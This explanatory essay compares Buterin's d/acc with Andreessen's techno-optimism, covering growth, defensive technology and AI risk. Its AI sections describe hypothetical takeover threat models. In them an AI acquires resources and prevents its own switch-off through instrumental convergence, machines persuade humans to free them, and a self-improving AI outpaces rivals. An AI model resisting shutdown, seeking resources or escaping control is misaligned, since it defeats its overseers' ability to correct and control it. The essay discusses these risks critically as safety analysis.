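# Vitalik Buterin's "My techno-optimism": defensive acceleration (d/acc) as an answer to Marc Andreessen

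## Andreessen's manifesto and Buterin's answer to its case for growth

*My techno-optimism* is an essay of about 10,000 words by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central owner). He published it on 27 November 2023 in reply to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen had posted on 16 October. Andreessen helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Both men think technology has made human life far better, but they disagree about whether developing more of it faster is always an improvement, especially about AI. Buterin proposes speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power, an approach he calls d/acc.

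Two terms recur in the dispute. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a loss from which humanity could never recover.

### The case for growth

Andreessen argues that "everything good is downstream of growth". He thinks a society that stops growing turns to zero-sum thinking, in which one person's gain must be another's loss, then to infighting and collapse. He counts only three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Since rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep producing growth forever. It raises productivity, so people produce more from fewer inputs. Prices then fall, which amounts to a raise for everyone who buys the product.

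Andreessen argues that markets are the best way to get the technology built. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he says that prices carry information about what people want and what is scarce, which no central planner can gather. He also argues that most of the benefit goes to users, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the economic value it produces. Because the other 98% goes to the rest of society, Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

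Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine, a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land. In his account, falling prices leave people with money to spend, their spending creates demand, and entrepreneurs meet that demand with new products, which push prices down again. He says this spiral has run for hundreds of years and by 2019 had given the world more jobs at higher wages than ever before. Nobody directs the spiral, but Andreessen wants people to accelerate it deliberately by using AI to make intelligence abundant and nuclear power to make energy abundant.

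He then names his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. The list includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", along with the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence of its safety. His best evidence against caution is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle and thinks the failure may be the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Delays like this harm people, although nobody can identify which people were harmed.

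Andreessen reasons about AI in the same way. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die for want of an AI that somebody blocked is "a form of murder". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked who was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. The second question is harder for Andreessen. His conclusion holds only if AI would cause few deaths, which he doesn't argue in the manifesto, though he had done so four months earlier.

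### Why Andreessen dismisses AI extinction

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) on 6 June. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

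He adds that the fear is unscientific because its proponents do not say what observation would prove them wrong, or how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He also questions their motives. Economists use the American prohibition of alcohol to distinguish "Baptists", who sincerely want a ban, from "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from one. Andreessen puts salaried AI risk researchers among the Bootleggers and describes the wider movement as an apocalypse cult.

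The attack on motives is the weakest part, since it applies equally to Andreessen. His firm makes money when AI companies grow, and it helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political spending committee, as Johnston (2026) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*. The complaint about testability is stronger, and Buterin himself calls the extinction scenario "a speculative hypothesis". But nobody has a test that would show superintelligence to be safe either. In calling the fear of AI a category error, Andreessen assumes that only living things can pursue goals, but a chess program pursues checkmate without wanting anything. Whether a far more capable program could pursue something harmful in the same way depends on how people build it, and its lack of an evolutionary past does not settle the question.

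This matters more now that Andreessen thinks AI is at human level. In June 2026, he said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had reached artificial general intelligence about three months earlier (Hale, 2026, *We crossed that about 3 months ago*).

In the June essay, Andreessen does accept two dangers from AI. One is that China will come to dominate the technology, so he wants the West to develop it faster. The other is that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI to do harm. He would counter them with existing criminal law and by using AI for cyberdefense and biological defense. Buterin proposed something close to this five months later, but Andreessen wants defense in addition to the fastest possible development of everything else.

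### Effective accelerationism

Some of the manifesto's vocabulary comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible. The New Atlantis recounts in *Tech Strikes Back* that a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), the movement's founders argue from thermodynamics that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all such arrangements. They also argue that regulators work from simple models of a chaotic system, so their interventions mostly get in its way. The founders declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not stay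 human. One reader of the post replied with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because nature will make good use of the patient's nutrients. The reply is fair, because people shouldn't want something just because the universe favors it.

Andreessen had put "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, as 404 Media noted in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, and his manifesto lists Beff Jezos first among its "patron saints". But he differs from the founders of e/acc on the place of humans. He calls the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and insists that all the machines work for us.

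### What Buterin accepts

Buterin agrees with much of Andreessen's case for growth. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century, which rises steeply in rich and poor regions alike. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible on it, but the gains from food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure far outweigh them. Buterin concludes that "the costs of even a decade of delay are incredibly high". He worries that many people have forgotten this, and he thinks slowing down even one sector is risky because sectors depend on one another.

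Buterin also agrees that caution can cause deaths. He writes that the US Food and Drug Administration is far too willing to delay or block drugs, and cites the slow approval of Covid tests and vaccines and of malaria vaccines. He caricatures bioethicists as treating 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. He blames the 1970s "limits to growth" thesis, which held that a growing population would exhaust the Earth's resources, for inspiring China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India. In *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, Roberts (2023) read the essay as an endorsement of much of the manifesto, with more caution about AI. That reading is accurate but incomplete, because Buterin's disagreement with Andreessen starts before he discusses AI.

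### Speed and direction

Buterin depicts three views of humanity's position. Opponents of technology see safety behind and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. On his view, people have to choose a path as well as a speed, because "not just magnitude but also direction matters". He does not expect the formula "maximize profit" to find the right path without deliberate human choice.

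Andreessen's own description of a market suggests why it might not. A sale goes through when buyer and seller both benefit, but a family living downwind of the factory is neither buyer nor seller. The Nordhaus figure also leaves out harm to third parties, because it describes only how the gains from a technology are divided.

Buterin's evidence is environmental. He treats climate change as a major exception to a century of improvement, one that could plausibly kill more people than major wars, and then asks how people dealt with earlier damage:

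- **Air pollution.** The Great Smog of London in 1952 was not even the peak. Pollution was worse in the late 19th century, when people accepted it as normal, and it has since fallen for decades. Buterin saw the end of a similar change in China, where the smog of 2014 cut life expectancy by an estimated five years or more and the air by 2020 often seemed as clean as in many Western cities.
- **The ozone layer.** It has been recovering for decades, because governments agreed to protect it in treaties such as the Montreal Protocol.
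- **Solar power.** Panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate had moved engineers to work on them and companies and governments to pay for the research.

From these examples he concludes that version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem and version N+1 often fixes it, but only when people set out to make that happen. He credits the fixes to coordinated, intentional action and explicitly rejects the idea that a "techno-capital machine" produced them.

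Ozone is the strongest of Buterin's cases, since a treaty was responsible for the improvement. Solar power is more mixed, because firms brought the price down, though Buterin's claim is about what prompted them to. He doesn't estimate what would have happened without the public effort in any of the cases. Andreessen's manifesto argues that advanced societies repair their environment and stagnant ones ruin it, citing the Aral Sea, which Soviet planners devastated. Nuclear power is a more awkward case for Buterin. If Andreessen is right about its history, coordinated public intention also stopped a source of zero-emission energy. Buterin's own complaint about drug approval raises the same problem. The record supports the view that some problems need deliberate effort, which is enough to refute the idea of a self-correcting machine, but it gives much less reason to expect that people will direct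 that effort well.

### Problems that leave no time for a fix

In an online discussion of the essay, a reader objected that smog, acid rain and ozone loss had all existed for years before anyone solved them. People must survive version N of a technology to build version N+1, so a long record of successful fixes offers no reassurance if version N could wipe out humanity quickly.

Another participant answered that this assumes a single AI could pull far ahead of all the others. Suppose that what an AI can accomplish in the world grows like the logarithm of its resources, meaning its computing power multiplied by any gains from better algorithms. Increasing those resources from one million to ten million would then raise what it can accomplish only from 6 to 7, or by about a sixth. People who kept most of the computers and weapons could then use an older version that they trusted to contain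 a rogue system. This would not work if returns did not diminish in this way. The participant thought that the data on existing algorithms showed diminishing returns, but granted that a better algorithm might avoid them.

Buterin concedes the objection for AI. He writes that a nuclear war, an artificial pandemic or the worst climate change would leave islands of civilization to rebuild, while a superintelligent AI that turned on humanity "may well leave no survivors". He therefore uses the history of smog only to argue against the idea that progress needs no deliberate direction, and does not rest his hopes for AI on it. The concession still leaves him with a problem, because in each of his examples people organized after years of visible damage. Defenses against a fast and final threat have to be ready beforehand, so their builders will have to find another way to persuade the public to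 pay for them.

### Whose military technology?

Buterin also doubts that faster is better for weapons. Andreessen argues that military strength comes from technological strength, that a technologically strong America is "a force for good in a dangerous world", and that weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. In the June essay he named Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest AI risk. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) returned to the theme in *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called American technology supremacy a political issue as important as any other.

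Buterin grants that enthusiasm for military technology was easy to understand in 2023, when American weapons were going straight to the defense of Ukraine. As a general principle, he argues, it requires believing that the dominant technological power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future. He asks whether an e/acc supporter has to be an "America maximalist" who bets everything on the government's present and future morals and on the country's continued success.

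Buterin does not say here what a democracy should do when an autocratic rival is building the same weapons, and that is the strongest consideration on Andreessen's side. But Andreessen's argument is about liberal democracies, and it holds only while the country with the best weapons remains one. His manifesto also lists statism and authoritarianism as enemies, so he has some reason to worry about who will control those weapons later.

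## Why Buterin treats AI as an exception, and who he thinks should control it

Buterin thinks the opponents of new technology have nearly always been wrong, but he treats AI as an exception because he sees it as "a new type of mind" that could overtake human mental abilities and become the dominant species on the planet. In *My techno-optimism* he puts it in a much smaller class than most technologies, with the origin of life, the rise of multicellular organisms, humans surpassing monkeys and perhaps the Industrial Revolution. He observes that people who dismiss worries about AI tend to class it with the printing press, the telephone, contraception and the airplane. All of these upset an existing order, and on balance the pessimists were mistaken about them.

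Much depends on which class AI belongs to. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Buterin granted that AI had so far "absolutely been a tool". He based his case on the trend of machines acquiring abilities that people had called uniquely human. That trend is good evidence that AI will become more capable, but it doesn't show that AI will act for itself rather than for its owners. The Industrial Revolution even counts slightly against him, because machines surpassed human muscles and people stayed in charge. So the comparison is mostly a reason to consider AI separately, and Buterin then describes three dangers.

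### Extinction

Buterin's argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same intermediate steps useful. He names two, acquiring resources and staying safe. Suppose a company tells a very capable AI to forecast the weather as accurately as possible. More computers would improve the forecasts, so the AI has a reason to acquire them. It can't forecast if somebody switches it off, so it also has a reason to prevent that. Neither step requires hatred of humans or a fear of death, so Andreessen's point that AI is not alive doesn't refute the argument. Buterin adds that the Earth contains a lot of resources and that humans are a predictable threat to such a system's safety. An AI powerful enough to act on both facts would have reasons to get rid of people.

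Buterin says nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of loving and protecting humans, the obvious remedy, in a way that would still work in the first situation its designers had not expected.

Instrumental convergence describes what would be useful to an AI that pursues an open-ended goal. It does not settle whether training produces AIs that pursue such goals at people's expense. Buterin concludes only that these arguments have survived more than a decade of scrutiny and so deserve at least a little worry. Surviving that scrutiny is modest evidence, because nobody had a superintelligence to test the arguments on.

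Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI would kill everyone, which he compares to a person's chance of dying from injury or another non-biological cause. His own estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction was about 10% in 2023, and he told 80,000 Hours that it had since fallen to 8% or 9%. One reason was that AI seemed to him to have improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, and he suspected that developers had made a jump in training budgets that they could not repeat. He also thought the public had begun to take the risk seriously. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the apparent slowdown no longer supports the lower figure.

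Wiblin, whose own estimate was about 10%, called this almost the most inconvenient probability a person could have. If the risk were one in 10,000, the benefits of fast AI would clearly outweigh it, and if it were one in two, continuing would be crazy. A figure in between makes the choice less clear, but it still matters to Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths. For example, if a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point in a world of eight billion people, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. That is more than AI could save in a year even if it prevented every death, since roughly 60 million people die each year. The comparison depends on whether a delay would lower the risk by that much, and Buterin gives no estimate of this.

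### Humans as pets

Buterin's next worry applies even if superintelligence never harms anyone. He asked people to name a fictional or other depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the setting of a series of Iain Banks novels. Humans in the Culture are healthy and comfortable, and most choose to die at about 400. But superintelligent AIs called Minds run everything, and human characters who seem to be doing something important are usually acting for a Mind. Buterin quotes Gavin Leech's essay *Against the Culture*, which says that the Minds don't need the humans, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He doubts that the Minds would use human agents at all, since he can't see why they wouldn't do everything themselves, and he regards the humans as pets.

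Buterin expects that an arrangement like the one in Star Trek, where computers take orders from people, would not last. People would be less intelligent and less informed than their machines, so civilizations that let the machines decide would outperform those that insisted on human control. The machines might also talk people into freeing them. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and having plenty of time to persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free.

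Novels show only what people can imagine, so the argument depends mainly on competition. It fails if nobody has to compete, either because one power dominates or because every country keeps an agreement to leave humans in command. Buterin would find little comfort in either outcome, since both would probably require the concentrated power he fears.

Wiblin doubted that being a pet would be so bad. He had enjoyed his childhood, when adults kept him safe though he didn't understand what they were doing, and he could imagine enjoying something like it again. Buterin accepted that people differ on this, but pointed to people with more than ten million dollars who could retire in luxury and keep working because they want to do bigger things. Wiblin answered that such people get far more news coverage than the many who are happy with a quiet family life. Neither cited polling, and they disagreed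 about values as much as facts. But a society could let some people retire in comfort while others still make real decisions, and Buterin's complaint is that superintelligence would leave no one with real decisions to make.

### A dictatorship that never ends

Buterin uses the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" to explain why even despots have had limited power. Orders traveled slowly, rulers could not watch everyone, and they depended on local agents who did not always obey. He thinks modern transport made distance much less of an obstacle in the 20th century, which helped make the totalitarian empires of the 1940s possible. AI could do the same for rulers' limited attention. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he fears that similar methods would let 500 people rule a country. He told 80,000 Hours that Russia already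 lets protests happen, identifies the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and comes for them days or months later.

AI could also replace the people who carry out orders. Buterin says individuals who refused or hesitated to follow orders prevented nuclear wars, let the Berlin Wall open and saved lives during the Holocaust. A dictator with a robot army would not need anyone's cooperation, and could invade a neighbor within two hours of getting drunk and angry. Buterin also quotes a writer called 0xAlpha, who argues that rulers have always had to give their people some justification for a war, however thin, and that robot armies would remove even that need.

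Buterin infers from these changes that lock-in is possible, meaning a state of affairs that nobody can undo. Opponents of past regimes could regroup far away, but AI surveillance might leave future opponents nowhere to go.

This is the least speculative of the three dangers, because governments already use AI for surveillance. The claim that such a regime could last forever is harder to support, because dictatorships also fall when foreign armies defeat them or their rulers turn on one another, and watching the public doesn't prevent either. Permanent rule is therefore most plausible for a regime that controls the whole world, and Buterin worries that some plans for preventing extinction would create one.

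Wiblin suggested that people may disagree about AI safety more because of how much they trust authority than because of any technical question. He traced his own relative trust to growing up in Australia under a fairly benevolent government. Buterin replied that he was from "Mother Russia" and that distrust of authority extends well beyond American libertarians. He said many people might accept their own government taking over the world, but few would accept a major government chosen at random.

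### One global project

Many people who worry about AI want a single international body to build superintelligence. One proposal is for a "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC. Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single body could shut the AI down if something went wrong, and that countries and companies would not take risks to beat each other. A milder version is the "pivotal act", in which people build an AI to do one thing that makes the world safer and then stop. His example was an AI that develops a full set of defensive technologies and destroys every large cluster of AI chips, which would give humanity a couple more decades.

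He objects that a successful consortium would turn into a minimal world government, and that people don't trust anyone with that much power. His evidence is polls he ran on three platforms in November 2023, which asked whether people would prefer one group to have advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or a ten-year delay for everyone. The group was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. A majority chose the delay in all nine cases, by at least two to one in seven.

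The samples were small, and the respondents were people who saw Buterin's posts and chose to answer. Buterin concedes that the samples were small but thinks the uniform results make up for it. Uniform results don't remove the selection bias, because his followers on one platform probably resemble his followers on another. The question was also worded as if a delay would work everywhere. A respondent who expected China or a secret military project to ignore the delay might have answered differently. The polls are better evidence that Buterin's followers dislike a monopoly than that the public wants a delay.

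Buterin thinks licensing schemes for AI meet resistance because they would leave development to a few approved companies. He asks whether a complete ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular if governments also required developers to release all permitted models as open source.

Buterin cites OpenAI as a recent example of what can go wrong when a few people hold power. A nonprofit board controlled the company to keep it from taking dangerous risks for profit. That month the board tried to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and would not explain its reasons until employees threatened to quit en masse. Buterin calls the structure well-intentioned but "an abject failure", because an unaccountable handful of people made key decisions on secret information. He sees "far too many plans to save the world" that involve giving a small group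 such power and hoping it acts wisely.

The episode also supports nearly the opposite lesson, that the board had too little power. It had formal authority over Altman but could not use it once the staff took his side. If its purpose was to restrain the company, it needed more power as well as more openness. A global consortium would face both problems. It would need enough power to overrule the engineers and companies it depended on, and someone else would then need to be able to overrule the consortium.

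Buterin also worried about what else governments would do with such a body. He told Wiblin that anyone strong enough to stop superintelligence, which could be worth trillions of dollars to its builder, could also ban genetic enhancement or enforce an end to economic growth. Nuclear weapons inspectors have intrusive powers, but these apply only to nuclear weapons, and he could not think of an equally clear boundary for AI. As a partial measure, he favored exempting any AI that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. The main benefits of open models, such as keeping data private and not depending on a company's service, come from running them at home, so the exemption would protect those benefits while leaving the largest systems open to regulation. It would not work forever, because he expects that even a laptop could eventually run a superintelligence.

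### Many competing AIs

Opponents of a single project often prefer what Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, would have a powerful AI, so that none could dominate the others. Buterin grants that political theory from before superintelligence favors it, but he doubts whether the balance would last.

Buterin's test case is Ethereum, whose maintainers run several competing versions of its software, called clients. The community tries to stop any one client from controlling more than half of the network, and the share of the leading client, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%. Buterin credits deliberate effort, "not some automatic market process", and stresses that many ordinary markets have proved to be natural monopolies. The example shows that people can reverse a concentration of power if they have time and the leader can't stop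 them. Buterin thinks superintelligence would remove both conditions, because an AI that improves itself could pull ahead quickly, and nothing could restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than humans.

Buterin made the point about speed more precisely on 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens.

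As a made-up example, let *x* be the capability of an AI, and let two AIs start at 1.1 and 1.0. Under exponential growth, dx/dt = 0.1x, both grow at a constant 10% per unit of time, so the leader stays 1.1 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose that a more capable AI is better at improving itself, so that dx/dt = 0.1x². The proportional growth rate is then 0.1x, which starts at 11% for the leader and 10% for the follower and rises for both. The solution is x(t) = x₀ / (1 − 0.1x₀t), where x₀ is the starting value.

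| Time | Follower | Leader | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

For the first half of this period the follower has little reason for alarm, but then it loses almost at once. The equation makes the leader infinitely capable shortly after time 9, so it can describe a real system only for a while. It also assumes that the two never learn from each other, whereas real rivals copy methods and hire each other's staff. If improvement gets harder as capability rises, so that growth is slower than exponential, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks and the follower gradually catches up. Buterin doesn't show which kind of growth to expect. He also described a worse possibility, in which one developer discovers something that multiplies its computing power by 100 and uses the advantage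 to find every later improvement first.

A stable balance would not satisfy him anyway. If all the powerful actors are AIs, humans are still pets.

### Merging with AI

Buterin therefore prefers that humans become superintelligent themselves. He would start with tools that keep a person involved, such as an AI version of Photoshop in which the artist and the AI revise a draft together, rather than an image generator that does nearly everything from a single prompt. He also likes the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI's planning, action and interpretation of the world into separate parts, with people giving feedback between them. He thinks keeping people involved could also be safer, because people who take part at each step have less reason to hand the high-level planning to a machine.

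Buterin doesn't think tools would be enough, because someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do. Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, could cut the time people and machines take to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain might follow, and eventually uploading, or running a human mind on a computer. Since these devices could read and write thoughts, he wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead the work, ahead of closed companies and venture capital funds. He also thinks merging people with AI has a practical advantage over campaigns to pause AI, because it gives developers something to build instead of only telling them to stop.

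In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that anyone serious about preserving human value should not start by connecting everybody's brain to an AI and promising to protect that value later. The commenter wanted to start from human lives as they are now and "first do no harm". Buterin partly answers this in the essay. He admits that connecting brains to AI may be irreversible and may further advantage powerful people, but argues that both problems are worse with a superintelligence that operates independently of humans. This is a good reply to someone who expects independent superintelligence to arrive regardless, but a weaker one to someone who would rather prevent both.

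Wiblin thought merging was a false hope. His first reason was that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, well before the interfaces were ready. Buterin had no specific answer. He did say his own forecasts ranged from five years to 500, that he could be "totally wrong" about the path, and that people should explore perhaps ten paths at once.

Wiblin also compared the merged mind to an airplane built around a bird. If the aim is to fly from New York to London as fast as possible, the bird only slows the plane down. Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, while success in the human world depends on politics, deception and social judgment, for which evolution has prepared people well. He added that developers already build the plane around a bird by training AI on enormous amounts of human text and video. This shows that human thought is useful to AI, but an AI that has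 learned what it needs from the data no longer has to be merged with a human.

Buterin conceded that competition might eventually remove the human part. He cited *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of uploaded minds that copy themselves until none can afford leisure. Buterin called it "a real fear" that, in such an economy, only less and less conscious minds would be able to pay for their own computation.

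His argument about Star Trek leads to the same difficulty. If civilizations that leave decisions to machines outperform those that keep humans in command, they should also outperform those that keep a slower human brain in the system. Merging with AI then preserves human control only if somebody stops the development of AI without humans in it, which Wiblin thought would be very hard. Buterin writes that stopping every small group with a few graphics chips would take a powerful world government, the outcome he most wants to avoid. The hardware pause he proposed in 2025 would switch off most industrial AI chips for a limited time, so it could only delay such AI.

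## The case for technologies that favor defense

Buterin's main proposal in *My techno-optimism*, d/acc, aims to shift the offense-defense balance toward defense. The proposal would make sense even if nobody ever built a dangerous AI. He judges technologies by their effect on this balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to protect. He uses "attack" broadly, for anything that goes against people's interests and that they feel they have to react to.

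### What each "d" adds

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin expands the name to "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration". Defensive technologies protect people from attackers or from nature. "Differential" means prioritizing them over technologies that mostly help attackers. "Decentralized" and "democratic" mean that no small elite should control them or decide for everyone else what is true or good. Buterin explains why he wants all these elements together by considering what happens when each one is left out.

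Buterin argues that decentralizing and accelerating technology while ignoring defense amounts to a decentralized e/acc. He says some people who use the d/acc label describe their focus as "OFFENSE". This approach might prevent a global dictatorship for a while. But where attack is easy, he expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. The approach also gives humans no protection against AIs more powerful than they are.

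If a central authority runs the defenses people build, it may itself be the danger. Buterin uses Covid as an example, writing that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The claim about research is weak, since nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory. The WHO's delay is better evidence, because one authority's mistake misled everyone who relied on it.

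The last option is to build decentralized defenses while slowing technology down overall. Buterin objects that delay does harm and that, without totalitarian control, whoever cheats most will get ahead. He accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far but doubts that restraint can work forever. Cheating is a problem for d/acc too, since d/acc does not stop a government from building weapons while its neighbors build defenses such as air filters. Buterin responds by choosing defenses that work whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

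### Mountains, steppes and free societies

Buterin also wants defense to be easy because he thinks free societies survive better where they are hard to conquer. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent while Nazi Germany and its allies surrounded it. They also helped people in Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, live outside any state's control, as the anthropologist James C. Scott has described. The Eurasian steppe had no such barriers, and Buterin told 80,000 Hours that life there encouraged a "kill or be killed" mindset. He thinks it is best for trade to be easy and invasion hard, as in Switzerland and many island states.

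A plausible explanation for these cases is that a society under constant threat needs a large army and a commander, who can then turn the army on the public. But Buterin picked cases that fit. Afghanistan had mountains to protect it and Tokugawa Japan had the sea, and neither was liberal. Easy defense can help a free society survive, but it doesn't make a society free, because secure borders protect whoever governs behind them. Buterin himself says he wants defense like Switzerland's, not like that of medieval lords in their castles.

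Buterin also argues that defensive technology helps groups without a central authority, because they are bad at punishing harmful behavior. He came to this view of punishment through Gitcoin Grants, a program that divides money among projects according to how many people donate to each. After some Twitter influencers did well in one round, he proposed letting people pay $1 to reduce what a project received, and many participants hated the idea. When such groups do try to punish people, the result can easily turn into mob justice. Good defenses make punishment less necessary. For example, if people can make vaccines quickly, they have less reason to go after those who spread a disease.

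### Differential technology development

The idea of speeding up protective technology is much older than d/acc. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg traces it to the Mohists, a school in ancient China that helped cities withstand sieges to try to make wars of aggression impractical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in 2002 and defined it as slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The physicist Michael Nielsen discusses this definition in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024).

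Buterin cites an Oxford paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), in which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose reducing risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive. They distinguish between safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors, gives code locks on nuclear weapons as an example of a safety technology because they modify the dangerous device itself. His example of a defensive technology is seat belts, which reduce the harm from a crash without changing the car's basic technology. His example of a substitute is solar power in place of coal.

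Sandberg also explains why helping defenders may work better than banning weapons. Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to hide and in demand, and none of the bans he reviewed was fully effective. One developer who misjudges the risk of a dangerous technology can harm everyone, whereas a protective technology may need only one funder who sees its value.

Buterin's main addition to differential technology development is the condition that defensive technologies should not concentrate power. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance, which can help governments enforce rules against dangerous weapons. Surveillance could therefore count as differential technology development, but a central authority that watched everyone would fail Buterin's condition. Buterin also applies the idea to everyday problems such as spam and scams, while Bostrom was concerned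 with threats to humanity's survival.

### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defense in the physical world by scale, into large things such as infrastructure and small things such as viruses. He divides defense in the digital world by whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is.

Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation. Buterin therefore wants resilient infrastructure, meaning equipment that lets people live without long supply chains. His example is Starlink, a satellite internet service that let Ukrainians stay online when the war damaged networks on the ground. Starlink is resilient but not decentralized, because one company can switch it off. Home solar panels and batteries fit his definition better.

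**Airborne disease.** In the 19th century, engineers brought cholera under control by cleaning the water supply, and Buterin wants to do the same for air. Filters remove virus particles before people inhale them, and they work even if nobody in the room knows about the disease. He has also funded some of this work. In 2021 he gave a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, to an Indian relief effort called CryptoRelief, which managed to sell them for about $470 million. Part of the money went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work on vaccines, early detection, cheap tests, masks and long Covid.

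**Cyber defense.** Websites need to keep out attackers who pretend to be thousands of people, but asking every visitor for identification would destroy privacy. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this because it lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, if a government has digitally signed a passport, the owner's phone can privately check the signature and produce a short proof that the owner holds a valid passport from that country. The phone also produces a code that would be the same if the owner tried again. The website can check the proof and refuse a second account with the same code, without learning which citizen is visiting. The proof shows only that the passport is genuine, so it would not stop someone from renting passports from their owners.

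**Information defense.** It is harder to agree on who is attacking when the dispute is about what is true. Buterin's favorite tool is Community Notes, which lets users of X, formerly Twitter, add context to other people's posts. The system favors notes that people with different politics find helpful. In simplified form, it explains each rating as

rating ≈ *f* + *h* + (*u* × *n*)

where *f* is how generous the rater usually is, *h* is how helpful the note is, and *u* and *n* are the political leanings of the rater and the note. The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, and then ranks notes by *h*.

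Suppose that 80 raters lean one way (*u* = 1), 20 lean the other way (*u* = −1), and all are equally generous (*f* = 0). Everyone in the larger camp approves of note A and nobody in the smaller camp does, so it gets 80 votes. Seventy percent of each camp approves of note B, so it gets 70 votes. The best fit is *h* = 0.5 and *n* = 0.5 for A, and *h* = 0.7 and *n* = 0 for B, so B ranks higher even though A got more votes.

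Community Notes makes it difficult for one camp to outvote the other, but both camps can agree on something false, and a correct note may fail because one camp refuses to accept it. Buterin acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that some people find Community Notes totally insufficient. He also admits in the essay that he is stretching the word "defense" when he applies it to tools that help well-meaning people reach agreement.

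### A pandemic in 2042

In *d/acc*, Buterin tells a story to show how the domains would work together. In 2042, prediction markets give a 60% chance that a new virus will cause at least 10,000 cases. A software update lets pocket air testers detect it, and instructions for making a vaccine locally are due within weeks. Most people rely on filtered air. About 60% put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay home if they test positive, and two months later the pandemic has disappeared.

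Suppose, for illustration, that each case would normally infect 3 others and that air filtering halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people then cut their own transmission by 60%, total transmission falls by a further 36% (0.6 × 0.6). Each case now infects 0.96 others (1.5 × 0.64), so the outbreak shrinks.

| Measures | New infections per case | Size of the tenth round of infections, starting from 1,000 cases |
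|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 59 million |
| Filtered air | 1.5 | 58,000 |
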